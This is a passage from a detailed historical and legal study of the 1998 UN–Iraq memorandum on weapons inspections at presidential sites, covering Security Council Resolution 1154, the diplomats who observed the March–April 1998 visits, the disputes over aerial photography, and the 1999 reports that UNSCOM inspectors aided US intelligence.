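According to the French account, Annan told the Council that the memorandum fully committed its signatories, and France concluded that it had binding force. States often use the title "memorandum of understanding" for documents that they do not intend to be legally binding, but the UN's lawyers seem to have agreed that this one was. In its *Juridical Yearbook* for 1998, the United Nations (1998) printed the memorandum in a chapter of treaty provisions.

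A Secretary-General cannot amend decisions that the Security Council has made under Chapter VII, even with the Council's support. Annan could therefore agree how inspectors would enter the compounds, but he could not give up their right to enter. The memorandum stayed within this limit by requiring the special procedures to comply with the Council's resolutions.

On 2 March the UN Security Council, again acting under Chapter VII, endorsed the memorandum in *Security Council resolution 1154 (1998) on the situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (1998) and looked forward to its "early and full implementation". The preamble calls the Council's earlier resolutions "the governing standard of Iraqi compliance", so Iraq could not argue that the memorandum had reduced its obligations. But the endorsement also meant that UNSCOM could not simply ignore the special procedures. Only the Council clearly had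 the authority to set them aside, as it did in 2002.

The Council endorsed the memorandum in Resolution 1154, a week before the Procedures existed. It asked Annan to report when they were final but did not reserve a right to approve them. His letter of 9 March asked only that the Council's president bring them to the members' attention. The resolution therefore did not directly approve the rules on notice, team size or Iraqi comments. The Procedures do not specify who could revise them. Annan presumably could, since he had drawn them up, but Iraq would probably have objected to any change it had not accepted.

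The threat of bombing that preceded the signing raises another legal doubt. In *Unilateral Enforcement of Resolution 687*, White and Cryer (1999), two lawyers at the University of Nottingham, point to the rule that an agreement brought about by a threat of force is void. They also conclude that the American and British threats of February 1998 had no legal basis. Together, these points suggest that Iraq could have challenged the memorandum, but it would have gained little. Its duty to admit inspectors came from the Council's resolutions, so without the memorandum it would still have had to admit them, but would have lost the diplomats and the special procedures.

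### Whether "severest consequences" authorized force

Resolution 1154 warned that any violation of Iraq's duty to give access "would have severest consequences for Iraq". All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for it, but they disagreed about whether a violation would by itself entitle member states to attack Iraq or whether the Council would first have to make another decision. Diplomats called this the question of automaticity.

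On 3 March James Rubin, the US State Department's spokesman, called the phrase "diplomatic code for military action". White and Cryer quote him as adding that military force would follow if Iraq broke the agreement. But the Russian delegate had told the Council that the resolution excluded "any hint of automaticity". China agreed, and White and Cryer cite similar speeches by nine other members, some clearer than others. One of the nine was Japan, which had sponsored the resolution with Britain.

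The text of Resolution 1154 supports the majority. When the Council wants to permit force, it usually authorizes states to use "all necessary means" or "necessary measures", and the resolution has no such wording. Its last paragraph leaves the Council in charge of ensuring implementation. White and Cryer add that when Iraq stopped cooperating that August, the Council itself took up the matter.

The drafting history supports the same conclusion. Lobel and Ratner (1999) report in *By passing the Security Council* that members who spoke in the Council said the sponsors had assured them the resolution did not automatically authorize force. Britain had also wanted the Council to declare Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire if it broke the agreement. The Council refused to use that term, which it had used before Western air strikes on Iraq in January 1993. Rubin responded that the final wording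 mattered less than the private discussions behind it, but those discussions are a poor basis for a legal claim when the other participants remembered them differently.

American and British officials also made an argument for using force that did not depend on Resolution 1154. In November 1990 the Council had adopted Resolution 678, which authorized states to use all necessary means to drive Iraq from Kuwait, to uphold "all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace in the area. The Council never rescinded it. The officials argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended the authority to use force, and that a serious Iraqi violation would revive it. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said that this authority already existed and that Resolution 1154 had not changed it. Prime Minister Tony Blair said that the new resolution had strengthened it.

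This argument is harder to dismiss because Resolution 678 is broadly worded. Frederic Kirgis acknowledged in *The Legal Background on the Use of Force to Induce Iraq*, published by the American Society of International Law, that a literal reading of the resolution could cover the disarmament terms of Resolution 687. He also set out the replies that "subsequent" resolutions could mean only those passed before November 1990, when the aim was to free Kuwait, and that Resolution 687 left any "further steps" to the Council.

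Lobel and Ratner stress that the Council declared the ceasefire once Iraq had accepted its terms, without waiting for Iraq to carry them out. They see this as evidence that the authority to use force ended at that point. Edwin Williamson, the State Department's legal adviser when the Council passed both resolutions, drew the opposite conclusion in a reply to Kirgis in March 1998. He argued that because the ceasefire rested on Iraq's acceptance, Iraq had undermined it by going back on its commitments. In his view, the threat to peace therefore remained, and so did the authority to remove it.

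Lobel and Ratner make the stronger argument. They show that the first American draft of Resolution 687 would have authorized the coalition to use all necessary means to guarantee Kuwait's border, and that the Council rejected this language as going too far. Members who refused standing permission to use force to defend the border Iraq had just crossed are unlikely to have implicitly granted it for disputes over inspections.

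Scholars also disagreed about how to read vague resolutions. Lobel and Ratner argue that ambiguous wording should count against the use of force, because the UN Charter prefers peaceful settlement and puts the Council in control. Ruth Wedgwood defended the American position in *The Enforcement of Security Council Resolution 687* (1998). By Lobel and Ratner's account, she argued that the United States could treat the ceasefire as suspended because the Council had found Iraq in serious violation. They reply that the Council had deliberately chosen terms weaker than "material breach". Michael Byers has defended intentional ambiguity as a pragmatic choice that can carry the Council through a political crisis while preserving the rules until conditions improve.

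In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without a new resolution and repeated the legal arguments they had made in February. Six Council members, including Russia and China, condemned the attack as unauthorized, while Japan, like the two governments, argued that existing resolutions provided a mandate. The same dispute returned before the 2003 invasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) records that China, France and Russia declared that a new resolution ruled out any automatic use of force. In its March 2003 letter to the Council, the United States again relied on revived authority to use force, according to Kirgis and O'Connell's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003).

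Resolution 1154 probably did not authorize an automatic attack, but Iraq could not safely rely on that. In March 1998 American forces were still in the Gulf, and Iraq had to judge whether Washington would act on its own interpretation of the resolution.

### Whether the deal weakened the inspectors

The simplest argument against the memorandum is that Resolution 707 had already demanded unconditional access to every building, so any special procedure for eight compounds gave the inspectors less than Iraq owed them.

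Butler compared the memorandum with the access he had before it. In December Aziz had told him that the palaces were absolutely closed, and now he could enter them. On 26 February he told reporters that the agreement strengthened UNSCOM. The French government likewise maintained that its proposals had not limited UNSCOM's powers and had opened places that inspectors had never been able to visit. These comparisons are fair, because although the memorandum added conditions to a legally unconditional right, it gave UNSCOM access to sites that it could not otherwise have entered without a war.

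On 24 February, the day after the signing and before the Procedures existed, Eisenstadt (1998) published a detailed critique of the memorandum, *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord*, for the Washington Institute, a policy research group. He objected that the words about security, sovereignty and dignity would give Iraq an excuse to obstruct inspections. The words closely resembled those of Ekéus's June 1996 agreement with Aziz, which Eisenstadt blamed for laying the groundwork for the crisis. His objection was strong, because Iraq had used the earlier language to put many security sites under special rules, and the new clause was no more precise. The Procedures later limited this problem inside the compounds, where paragraph 17 let the team overrule an Iraqi objection, but did not address it elsewhere in Iraq.

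He also worried about the diplomats, asking whether each inspector would need one at his side before opening a closet, and whether a diplomat's presence in one part of a compound would keep inspectors out of another. The Procedures largely settled this two weeks later by requiring only two diplomats for a whole team. He also suspected that Russian or Chinese diplomats might reveal an inspection's goals to Iraq, deliberately or by accident. If UNSCOM withheld the goals from them, it would offend their governments. The Procedures did not require inspectors to share their goals with the diplomats, but they also placed no specific duty of secrecy on the diplomats.

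Butler denied that the diplomats were chaperons, saying that they would watch the Iraqis as well as the inspectors and that an UNSCOM expert would lead each team. The diplomats' duty to watch for good faith did cover both sides, but the Procedures did not require a leader from UNSCOM, since the IAEA's Director General could also name the head of a team. Butler was speaking two days after Annan had presented the deal to the Council, at a briefing where a reporter asked whether he planned to resign. He could hardly have criticized the agreement there, so his praise is weaker evidence than the powers the Procedures gave him. He asked people to judge the agreement less by its fine print than by the "thumbprints" of Annan and Saddam Hussein on it.

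Eisenstadt saw Annan's personal involvement as a danger. He thought Annan had staked his reputation on the memorandum and would be reluctant to admit that Iraq had broken it, and that without Annan's word the United States would struggle to win support for using force. Annan had no formal role in deciding whether Iraq had complied. Butler would submit the reports, and when reporters asked him who had final responsibility, he named the Security Council. The United States had not agreed to defer to Annan either. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had already said, in remarks that Lobel and Ratner quote, that if "we don't like" the agreement, "we will pursue our national interest". But Annan's opinion would influence governments looking for a reason to avoid war, and Eisenstadt was right to expect him to want the agreement to succeed.

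Eisenstadt's broadest claim was that Iraq would learn that obstruction works. It had shut inspectors out and emerged with special rules, a visit from the Secretary-General and an agreement that Aziz called a victory. The special rules now covered every building inside the walls, and in this respect Iraq had done better than Butler's offer in January. But Iraq had also given up its absolute refusal and obtained no date for the end of sanctions. Different wording could not have removed Eisenstadt's objection, which concerned how Iraq had obtained the agreement. He predicted further obstruction and another crisis before long, and by August Iraq had again stopped cooperating with UNSCOM.

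## The visits of March and April 1998 and the role of the diplomats

Inspectors first used the special procedures between 26 March and 2 April 1998, when they entered all eight compounds accompanied by 20 diplomats. On 15 April Annan sent the Council two reports on the visits in a single document. Dhanapala, the head of the Special Group, wrote the main report, drawing on the diplomats' observations. Duelfer, who led the experts, added his own as an appendix. Both reports describe the same events, but Duelfer worried more about what would happen on a harder mission.

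### The course of the mission

The experts met in Bahrain on 21 March, trained there for four days and planned their routes into each compound. On 25 March they travelled to Baghdad, and Dhanapala handed the Foreign Ministry the formal notice that the Procedures required.

Their task was a baseline survey, a first visit that records what a site contains so that inspectors can better choose later targets. During the visits, Duelfer said publicly that he neither intended nor expected to find banned material, and that his aim was to uphold the right of access to all sites (Associated Press report in Minnesota Daily, *U.N. inspector says no material on weapons found in palaces*, 1998).

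Sources differ on the number of experts. Duelfer's report gives about 71 inspectors from 17 countries, but its attached list has 77 names. Leklem (1998), in *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'*, gives 88, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UN Agreement Under Early Pressure* (1998) gives 50. Some of the difference may depend on who was counted. Duelfer mentions himself, a chief expert, a deputy from the IAEA and 14 other IAEA experts separately from the 71, which would make 88 in total. But the list of 77 also covers both UNSCOM and the IAEA, so this sum cannot fully explain the difference. The list is probably the safest guide, because it names each person.

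| Date | Compound | Course of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 March | Radwaniyah | The group covered the south and south-east on the first day and the north on the second |
| 28 March | Tikrit | The group drove for more than three hours and finished the same day |
| 29 March | Mosul | Rain spoiled the aerial photographs; experts met site officials on 31 March and flew over again on 3 April |
| 29 March | Jabal Makhul | A smaller party finished in about three hours; experts returned on 31 March to study the heating and cooling system |
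| 30 March | Tharthar | Most of the group attended, and the site's technical managers answered questions |
| 30 March | Basra | 21 experts and three diplomats drove there, which took more than six hours |
| 1–2 April | Republican Palace | The helicopter flew on the second day, for 45 minutes |
| 1–2 April | Sijood | Work went smoothly, apart from a delay over one file |

Duelfer divided the experts into three entry sub-teams, each responsible for one sector of a compound. Smaller groups handled sensors, security outside and the headquarters. The experts briefly visited about 1,000 buildings in eight days.

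They spent seven of those days entering compounds and the other, 31 March, mostly writing reports and resurveying perimeters. On the entry days they averaged roughly 140 buildings, or nearly 50 for each entry sub-team. If a sub-team had stayed together for an eight-hour day, it would have had about ten minutes per building, including the walk to the next one. That is enough time to record that a building is a guesthouse or a garage, but far too little to search an office properly. Splitting up would have allowed more time in each building but required more diplomats to observe.

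Iraqi officials slowed the work further by coming in large numbers. The UN had about 25 vehicles and Iraq 40 to 50 or more, and the combined convoy sometimes stretched for over a kilometre. At the entrances to sites and buildings, Iraqis often outnumbered inspectors by at least five to one, so four inspectors could be in a villa with twenty minders. The Procedures did not limit the number of minders. Inspectors sometimes asked them to wait outside because, Duelfer wrote, the crowds "inhibited serious work". Dhanapala also reported the overcrowding but called it inconvenient.

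Both men thought Iraq had cooperated well enough for the experts to finish the survey. Where keys were missing, Iraqi officials often agreed to break down doors, including steel ones. They also readily agreed to return visits during the mission, such as those to Mosul and Jabal Makhul. Some were annoyed when several groups of experts came to the same place. Dhanapala attributed their annoyance to a poor understanding of the groups' different tasks.

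### What the observers were for

Annan (2000), in *Kofi Annan*, an interview for a Yale oral history project, recalled that Iraq had suggested observers before he left New York, to make sure that the inspectors behaved properly. Saddam Hussein complained to him that some inspectors did not respect Iraqi culture and dignity. According to The Independent, Saddam wanted the observers to be ambassadors, and he and Annan compromised on "senior diplomats".

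The Procedures that Annan issued in March broadened this into a duty to watch both sides. Iraqi minders escorted the inspectors and could object to what they did, while the inspectors chose what to examine and judged what it meant for Iraq's weapons programmes. The Procedures did not ask the diplomats to mediate by proposing compromises when the two sides disagreed. Butler said in a television interview a few days before the visits that the diplomats would act merely as observers, RFE/RL (1998) reported.

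Dhanapala wrote to about 60 governments, asking for senior diplomats who had experience of the region and were already in or near Baghdad. According to Aita's *Observers Named for Iraqi Presidential Site Teams* (1998), 28 governments replied, and Dhanapala published a first list on 19 March. All five permanent members of the Security Council supplied a diplomat, with the United States sending Ambassador Ryan Crocker. Half of the 20 diplomats who finally took part were ambassadors, which partly met Saddam's request.

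In practice the diplomats did more than observe. Dhanapala wrote that cultural differences and poor communication caused a few misunderstandings, which the two sides soon settled, often through the diplomats' "good offices". In diplomacy this phrase means an outsider's help in settling a dispute, which is close to mediation. The diplomats also attended a briefing by Rashid, the oil minister, at Iraq's request, and Dhanapala described them as always available to hear Iraqi officials. If Iraqi officials could take their comments about entering a building to the diplomats as well as the team, the diplomats might put pressure on the inspectors.

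In *Canaries in the cooling tower*, an article written years later, Duelfer recalled that the inspectors mockingly called the busloads of ambassadors the "dignity brigade". He described the whole mission as a circus. In CNN's *Showdown* (2002), he said the visits took place under "very artificial circumstances".

Duelfer was less critical in his 1998 report, where he wrote that the diplomats' presence had worked out "generally well" and had mostly not interfered with the inspections. He may have softened his criticism in an official report, especially as he wanted inspectors to be able to go back. His later remarks may be more candid, but he made them after the inspections had collapsed, and in 2002 he was also arguing for new rules. The 1998 report is better evidence of how the diplomats behaved, because he wrote it within days of the visits, for readers who could check it with people who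 had been there.

### The dispute over helicopter photography

The most serious argument of the mission began at Radwaniyah, the first compound. UNSCOM wanted to photograph the whole site from a helicopter to check inspectors' reports from the ground on the position and structure of each building. Iraq refused on grounds of national security. Dhanapala's report shows that Iraq objected to general photography of the site, rather than to pictures of a particular situation.

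On an earlier, more troubled flight, an Iraqi tackled an inspector who was taking photographs and tried to throw his camera out of the door, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Fear Renewed Iraq Confrontation*. In 1998 a diplomat was aboard the helicopter, and Iraq raised its objections on the ground instead.

Duelfer refused to continue the inspection without the flight. By his account, the Iraqis took the matter to the Secretary-General's representatives and then to Annan himself, rather than discussing it with his team. Annan supported UNSCOM, and Iraq gave way, agreeing to general photography for a "reasonable" length of time as an ad hoc arrangement. UNSCOM got all the pictures it needed from the helicopter.

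Dhanapala told the story differently. He wrote that negotiations took place on site, that Duelfer stressed UNSCOM's rights under the Council's resolutions, including Resolution 707, and that Iraq finally agreed. He did not mention the appeal to Annan. Both versions could be true if Iraqi officials negotiated on site with Dhanapala rather than with Duelfer, while others contacted New York. Dhanapala was one of Annan's representatives, so he was probably a party to the dispute he described. Another representative was Prakash Shah, an Indian diplomat whom Annan had appointed as his envoy in Baghdad on 5 March. The Acronym Institute quotes Annan as saying that Shah would give special attention to any crisis that "might benefit from intervention by United Nations headquarters". The quarrel fitted that description because it threatened to stop the first inspection, and Dhanapala later called Shah's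 role invaluable.

The agreement held at Tikrit, where nobody objected to the photography, but Iraq raised the issue again at the Republican Palace. Iraqi officials did not want flights over populated areas, which they said UNSCOM had avoided before, and they asked why UNSCOM needed a helicopter when it already had pictures from the U-2 aircraft. The flight took place a day late, with two diplomats aboard, and Iraq said that nobody could cite it as a precedent.

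Iraq's question about the U-2 was reasonable, but the helicopter let UNSCOM compare buildings from the air on the same day inspectors walked through them. UNSCOM also argued that nothing in the Procedures excluded aerial photography. UNSCOM had the better legal case, because the Council had granted the right to take aerial photographs in 1991 and a promise to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns did not withdraw it.

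UNSCOM had less success with landings. Iraq let its helicopter land inside a presidential site only once, at Radwaniyah, where the Portuguese ambassador needed to consult Dhanapala. At Basra, Iraq refused for reasons of national dignity, so the helicopter landed nearby and Iraq provided a car. UNSCOM had also hoped to spare people the long drive from Mosul to Basra by flying them, but Iraq would not let UNSCOM aircraft use any airfield except the Habbaniya base. The experts respected most of the objections based on dignity but reserved the right to land.

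Duelfer had won the photography dispute, but he saw it as a warning. He wrote that the episode might reflect "a fundamental change in the relationship" between Iraq and UNSCOM, and that Iraq could undercut inspectors if the Secretary-General's representative did not support them in future. The Procedures gave neither Annan nor his envoys a say in how a team searched, but after Radwaniyah, Iraqi officials knew that Annan would hear their objections while a team waited. Next time he might take longer to answer or look for a compromise. Even a failed appeal could give Iraq several hours to clear a building.

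Butler saw this as part of a wider Iraqi plan. In *Ambassador Richard Butler* (2001), also an oral history interview, he described repeated telephone calls from Aziz to Annan from late 1997 onwards. He thought it was enough for Iraq that Annan listened, whatever Annan decided, because the calls bypassed UNSCOM and marginalized it. Butler was hardly neutral, since he also said Iraq had duped Annan in the February agreement. But Duelfer's account of Radwaniyah, written days afterwards, describes the same tactic.

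Annan could reply that no rule would stop a government from telephoning the Secretary-General, and that his support for Duelfer ended the dispute without a breakdown. A refusal from Annan carried more weight with Iraq than one from an American inspector, and it may have discouraged objections at Tikrit the next day. Still, Annan could have supported Duelfer more effectively by sending the Iraqis back to him first, as the person in charge of the inspection, and answering their appeal only if the two sides failed to agree.

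### Diplomats who took Iraq's side

Duelfer also reported that, in "certain limited circumstances", diplomats challenged the experts' work and supported Iraqi views over UNSCOM's. At times he thought Iraq was raising spurious issues with the diplomats to put the experts on the defensive. He feared that the experts might respond by complaining about the Iraqis, leading to a damaging exchange of accusations. Such problems became less frequent as the mission went on, but he expected them to return, especially during true no-notice inspections.

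He did not name the diplomats or their governments, count the incidents, or say what the arguments were about, so readers cannot tell whether the incidents confirmed Eisenstadt's fears about Russian and Chinese diplomats or whether the diplomats were sometimes right. An inspector can ask an irrelevant question or behave rudely, and a diplomat assigned to watch for good faith would have had reason to report it. But the diplomats could take such complaints to Dhanapala, so they did not need to argue with an expert in front of the people he was inspecting.

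Dhanapala's report does not mention diplomats taking sides. It says that Iraqi officials occasionally objected to the experts' questions, and that the two sides had "different perceptions" of their relevance. Dhanapala and Duelfer may sometimes have been describing the same conduct, which Dhanapala called good offices and Duelfer called argumentation. If a diplomat suggested dropping a question to avoid a dispute, the minder would probably have seen this as helpful mediation, while the inspector would have seen it as taking Iraq's side.

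The reports understandably differ. Dhanapala was summarizing the observations of diplomats whom governments had lent him, and he had little reason to criticize them. Duelfer was responsible for the experts and had to think about how they would work next time. His account deserves more weight on this point because it was awkward for him to give and he carefully limited its claims.

### A diplomat in every building

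Iraq also stated that inspectors could not enter any building unless a diplomat was present. The Procedures had no such rule, and two diplomats were enough for a whole team. Duelfer complied because he had plenty of diplomats and was not trying to surprise anyone, but he recorded that his compliance did not bind future missions.

Even 20 diplomats were not always enough to watch every sub-team. Dhanapala admitted that transport problems had prevented this in exceptional cases, although he arranged a remedy whenever he heard of it. Basra had three diplomats for 21 experts. Under Iraq's rule, those experts could have worked in only three buildings at a time, an average of seven in each, even if Duelfer wanted smaller groups.

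The effect on a surprise inspection would be much greater. Suppose UNSCOM sends ten sub-teams to ten buildings with the minimum of two diplomats, and each search takes two hours. All ten sub-teams could enter at once under the Procedures, but only two at a time under Iraq's rule, so the last two would enter eight hours after the team arrived. Inspectors could guard the doors while they waited, but they could not see whether somebody inside was burning files or wiping computers.

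UNSCOM could have avoided the wait by bringing ten diplomats, but Iraq would have noticed their arrival, which might have given the inspection away. Of the diplomats on the first list, only the Hungarian and the Romanian were based in Baghdad. Those two would have been enough under the Procedures, but to bring ten, UNSCOM would have had to fly in senior diplomats from cities such as New York, Moscow and Stockholm. Iraq's rule therefore forced UNSCOM to choose between entering many buildings at once and keeping the inspection secret.

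The rule would also have let any diplomat hold up a search by staying outside a building, whether because they were late, tired or unwilling to enter. The Procedures gave diplomats no such power.

Iraq could argue that, if the diplomats were there to protect it from misconduct by inspectors, two of them could not witness what happened in ten buildings. But Iraq's own officials were in every building, usually in large numbers, and could report any misconduct to a nearby diplomat. Diplomats could also have moved between buildings without making anyone wait. A diplomat who arrived late would have missed some of the inspectors' conduct, but that seems a smaller loss than letting Iraq destroy evidence.

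### The value of the observers

The diplomats' clearest contribution was as witnesses. Butler recalled that Annan returned from Baghdad in February repeating Aziz's complaint that UNSCOM's inspectors behaved like "cowboys", although Annan later explained that the word was not his own. Six weeks later, diplomats from 20 countries, including Russia and China, had watched a large team work in the most sensitive places in Iraq. Dhanapala reported on their behalf that relations between the two sides had been "correct" and both had shown professionalism and restraint. UNSCOM could not have answered Aziz's complaint as convincingly by itself. The inspectors and the minders may also have behaved better because the diplomats were watching.

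Iraq still misused the results. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes Aziz as saying on Iraqi television on 21 April that air, soil and water samples from the sites had proved the allegations against Iraq false. UN officials said that the visits had been preliminary and that they had not yet reached any conclusion about the sites. Iraq had also largely emptied the buildings beforehand. The diplomats could report on how inspectors and minders behaved, but they had no expertise or authority to judge whether Iraq had disarmed.

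It is harder to say how much the observers did to calm the visits or settle disputes quickly. Dhanapala gave them some credit, but both he and Duelfer also praised the senior Iraqis who came to the sites. Rashid was present throughout, and Saddam's secretary, Abid Hamoud, attended most visits. Senior officials could usually end a dispute faster than a foreign ambassador because they could order a guard to open a door, while an ambassador could only recommend it. Dhanapala noticed that junior officials who had never met inspectors sometimes hesitated until orders arrived from above. When inspectors at the Republican Palace wanted to enter the living quarters of staff families, the people on the spot or their superiors quickly settled the matter.

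The visits were also an easy test. The experts were not searching for weapons, and Duelfer let some Iraqi refusals pass because they did not affect the survey. The diplomats' presence therefore caused only minor difficulties. UNSCOM's planners had to transport and look after the diplomats as well as their own people, and the experts occasionally had to argue with them. In a surprise search for documents, the same arguments would have done more harm, because the delay would have helped anyone trying to destroy evidence.

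Most of these problems came from practices that the Procedures did not require. Two observers who watched the search in silence and reported afterwards would have delayed a team very little.

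## What inspectors could record and who could learn of it

The diplomats could report an inspector who behaved badly, but they had no control over what inspectors recorded in notebooks or on camera. Iraq raised this worry at Radwaniyah, citing UNSCOM's promise to respect Iraq's concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity". Inspectors and Iraqi officials had to settle what those words meant on site, as each dispute arose.

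### Three interests in one phrase

Security here means keeping facts from an enemy who could use them in an attack. Sovereignty concerns who gives orders on the site, and dignity concerns the respect due to the head of state. In the report Annan sent to the Council in April 1998, Dhanapala put the security objections in one group and those about sovereignty and dignity in another. The table separates all three and adds some objections raised before the visits.

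| Interest | What Iraq objected to |
|---|---|
| Security | Maps of the compounds, U-2 flights, photography from helicopters, satellite positioning devices, sketches of buildings, photographs of soil-sampling points, unlimited access to state documents, examination of computers |
| Sovereignty | UNSCOM's choice of team members, questions that Iraq thought irrelevant, UN aircraft at airfields other than Habbaniya, a duty to report changes to the compounds |
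| Dignity | Helicopter landings inside the walls, entry to the leadership's offices and living quarters, entry to buildings without a diplomat |

Some objections fit more than one row. Iraq claimed a say in who served on Ritter's team, which is a matter of sovereignty, but it also feared that the Americans on the team would spy.

Concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity each need a different remedy. A host worried about security needs limits on what inspectors record and on who sees it later. A dispute over sovereignty needs a rule about who decides. Inspectors can often respect the host's dignity by sending a smaller party or waiting a few minutes at the door. The 1998 arrangements did most for dignity. The 20 diplomats could confirm that the inspectors behaved courteously, but they protected no military secrets and also learned something about the compounds.

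### Devices, drawings and soil

Iraq had an obvious military reason to object to satellite positioning devices, because the coordinates that identify a building for an inspector can also guide a missile to it. Dhanapala wrote that the two sides reached a compromise at Radwaniyah, but he did not give its terms. The compromise applied only to initial visits, and UNSCOM still maintained that the devices were standard equipment.

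Iraq did not object to the devices at Tikrit on 28 March. At the Republican Palace and Sijood, the two sides used them to settle disagreements about boundaries. These facts weaken Iraq's objection but do not refute it, because the position of an outer wall, which Annan's surveyors had already recorded in February, is less useful to an attacker than the position of every building inside.

Iraq also objected to drawings and sketches. UNSCOM needed them for its baseline survey so that later teams could tell whether a building had changed. But a drawing can show an attacker which part of a building matters. Dhanapala reported only that the two sides resolved the issue "satisfactorily".

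The experts took soil samples at Radwaniyah without trouble. At Tikrit, Iraq allowed the sampling but at first objected to photographs of the spot. A soil sample proves little without a record of where it was taken, since the host can later deny that it came from the site. But a photograph may also show a guard post in the background. A close picture of the ground, with the location noted separately, would probably have documented the sample without showing the surroundings. Dhanapala mentioned "acceptable arrangements" but did not describe them.

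### Papers, computers and private rooms

Documents and computer disks are harder to protect than buildings. An inspector can leave a guard post out of a photograph, but usually has to read a file to learn whether it is relevant, and by then has seen any secrets in it.

The spring visits barely tested this problem, because Iraq had already removed almost everything worth checking and so risked little by agreeing to spot checks. At the Republican Palace, the experts checked documents at random and examined some computers, with Iraqi cooperation. Duelfer had limited these searches to spot checks "intended to set a precedent". The five compounds outside Baghdad had no documents or computers, and in Baghdad the team found only a few, at government offices such as the Presidential Diwan. At Sijood, Iraq delayed one file that the inspectors had asked for.

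The disputes about dignity hindered the inspectors less. At Jabal Makhul, Iraq proposed that UNSCOM's helicopter land just outside the compound, much as it did at Basra. This was less convenient for the inspectors, but they lost no information.

Entry to the leadership's offices and living quarters was potentially a more serious issue. Dhanapala wrote that the experts "by and large" respected Iraq's concerns about these rooms, but he did not list the rooms they left alone. Duelfer reported that Iraq had evacuated the part of the Republican Palace described as the president's, so the survey probably lost little by respecting privacy. In a real search, skipping an office would matter much more than skipping a bedroom, because an office is where Saddam's staff would most likely have kept any written orders to hide weapons.

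### Settlements without precedent

Throughout the visits, Iraq cited the 1996 rules for sensitive sites and argued that presidential sites deserved even greater sensitivity. UNSCOM replied, as it had over helicopter photography, that the Procedures excluded none of the activities Iraq objected to. Neither side gave way on the principle, but they made ad hoc arrangements so that the visits could continue. Dhanapala wrote that it was unclear whether these arrangements would apply to later visits.

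UNSCOM did not want its concession on positioning devices to bind future teams, and Iraq did not want its consent to helicopter photography to set a precedent either. Such reservations make compromise easier, because an official can give way once without giving up a claim. But Duelfer also hoped the mission would set some precedents. He counted the use of normal inspection techniques inside the compounds among its achievements, while Iraq did not even accept that the visits were a baseline survey.

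The next team would therefore have had to argue about every device again. Dhanapala's published report would not have helped much, because it left out the terms of the compromises on sketches, positioning devices and sampling photographs.

### Where the information went

Iraq also had "serious concerns" about what would happen to the information after the inspectors left. Aziz had already refused to give Butler a map of the compounds because he feared American bombing. During the visits, the experts replied that the information was "totally safe in the hands of UNSCOM". Dhanapala did not record any explanation of who would store the drawings, who could copy them, or how UNSCOM would detect a leak.

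The way UNSCOM recruited its inspectors made this assurance hard to believe. Governments lent it experts, who later went home with what they had learned, and it also depended on governments for intelligence. In an essay that ZNetwork carried years later, Ritter wrote that the CIA ran a support office for inspections in Bahrain with help from the British, Canadian and Australian services, and that only the United States and those three countries could use its intelligence support.

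According to Ritter, information also went the other way. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service noticed an officer of the Special Republican Guard in debriefing reports from the Bahrain office and hoped to recruit him. Ritter says he agreed to take a British intelligence officer into the Iraqi officer's office during an inspection and distract the Iraqi's colleagues. The British officer would then decide whether to leave instructions in the desk for contacting the service. According to Ritter, Butler approved the plan and the visit took place in September 1997, but Ritter never learned the result.

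Ritter is the only source for this story, and he had resigned from UNSCOM in protest at what he called a lack of American support. But the story implicates him in the kind of conduct Iraq complained about, which makes it somewhat more credible.

### What became public in 1999

On 6 January 1999, less than three weeks after the bombing that ended UNSCOM's work in Iraq, two American newspapers reported that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence. *Don't lose heart, Kofi Annan* (Duodu, 1999) quotes the Washington Post's report that Annan had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence of this. According to Annan's confidants, inspectors had helped collect intelligence that the United States used to try to undermine the Iraqi government.

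The Boston Globe reported, in an article republished by Global Policy Forum, that the United States supplied eavesdropping devices, including commercial scanners, that inspectors in Baghdad could use to listen to the radios and mobile phones of Iraq's security network. British, Israeli and American analysts helped interpret what the inspectors heard.

That day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman denied the Post's account of Annan's views. He said that Annan had only rumours, not evidence, and that Butler had "categorically denied" the allegations when Annan asked him about them. He also pointed out that UNSCOM had access to classified American intelligence, while Annan and his staff did not. Annan therefore could not easily check Butler's denial. Butler also denied the charge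 in public. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes him as saying, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!"

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko 1999) reported that the Clinton administration acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors, which it called a byproduct of their work, but denied working with them to eavesdrop on Saddam's security units as part of an effort to overthrow him. FAIR, an American media watchdog, quotes a New York Times report of 7 January in which officials said that American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. The next day, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman 1999) reported that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's inner circle for nearly three years.

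*The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that UNSCOM adopted a new American eavesdropping system in March 1998, the month the visits to the compounds began. Only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it. The experts who told Iraq that its information was safe came from many countries, and few of them can have known about it.

On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post made a more serious allegation, reporting that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM in order to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this from the operation Washington had already confirmed. By the Post's account, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the information they collected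 was unrelated to banned weapons.

CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that White House spokesman David Leavy would not say whether the United States had kept information from UNSCOM, but he insisted that everything the country did was to support the inspectors. His claim conflicts with the Post's account, which relied on unnamed officials and documents.

The United States obtained intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM, including communications of the people who protected Saddam. The evidence for this is the strongest because officials admitted it even though it embarrassed them. How far the United States used the inspectors as cover for its own purposes is less certain. Time quoted a senior American intelligence official who said the information had helped "only moderately". If they heard something interesting, another official asked, "are we supposed to put our fingers in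 our ears?"

Even if the spying was a byproduct, Iraq had little reason to be reassured, because it would suffer the same damage if a hostile government learned its secrets, whether or not anyone had planned it.

### The compounds as targets

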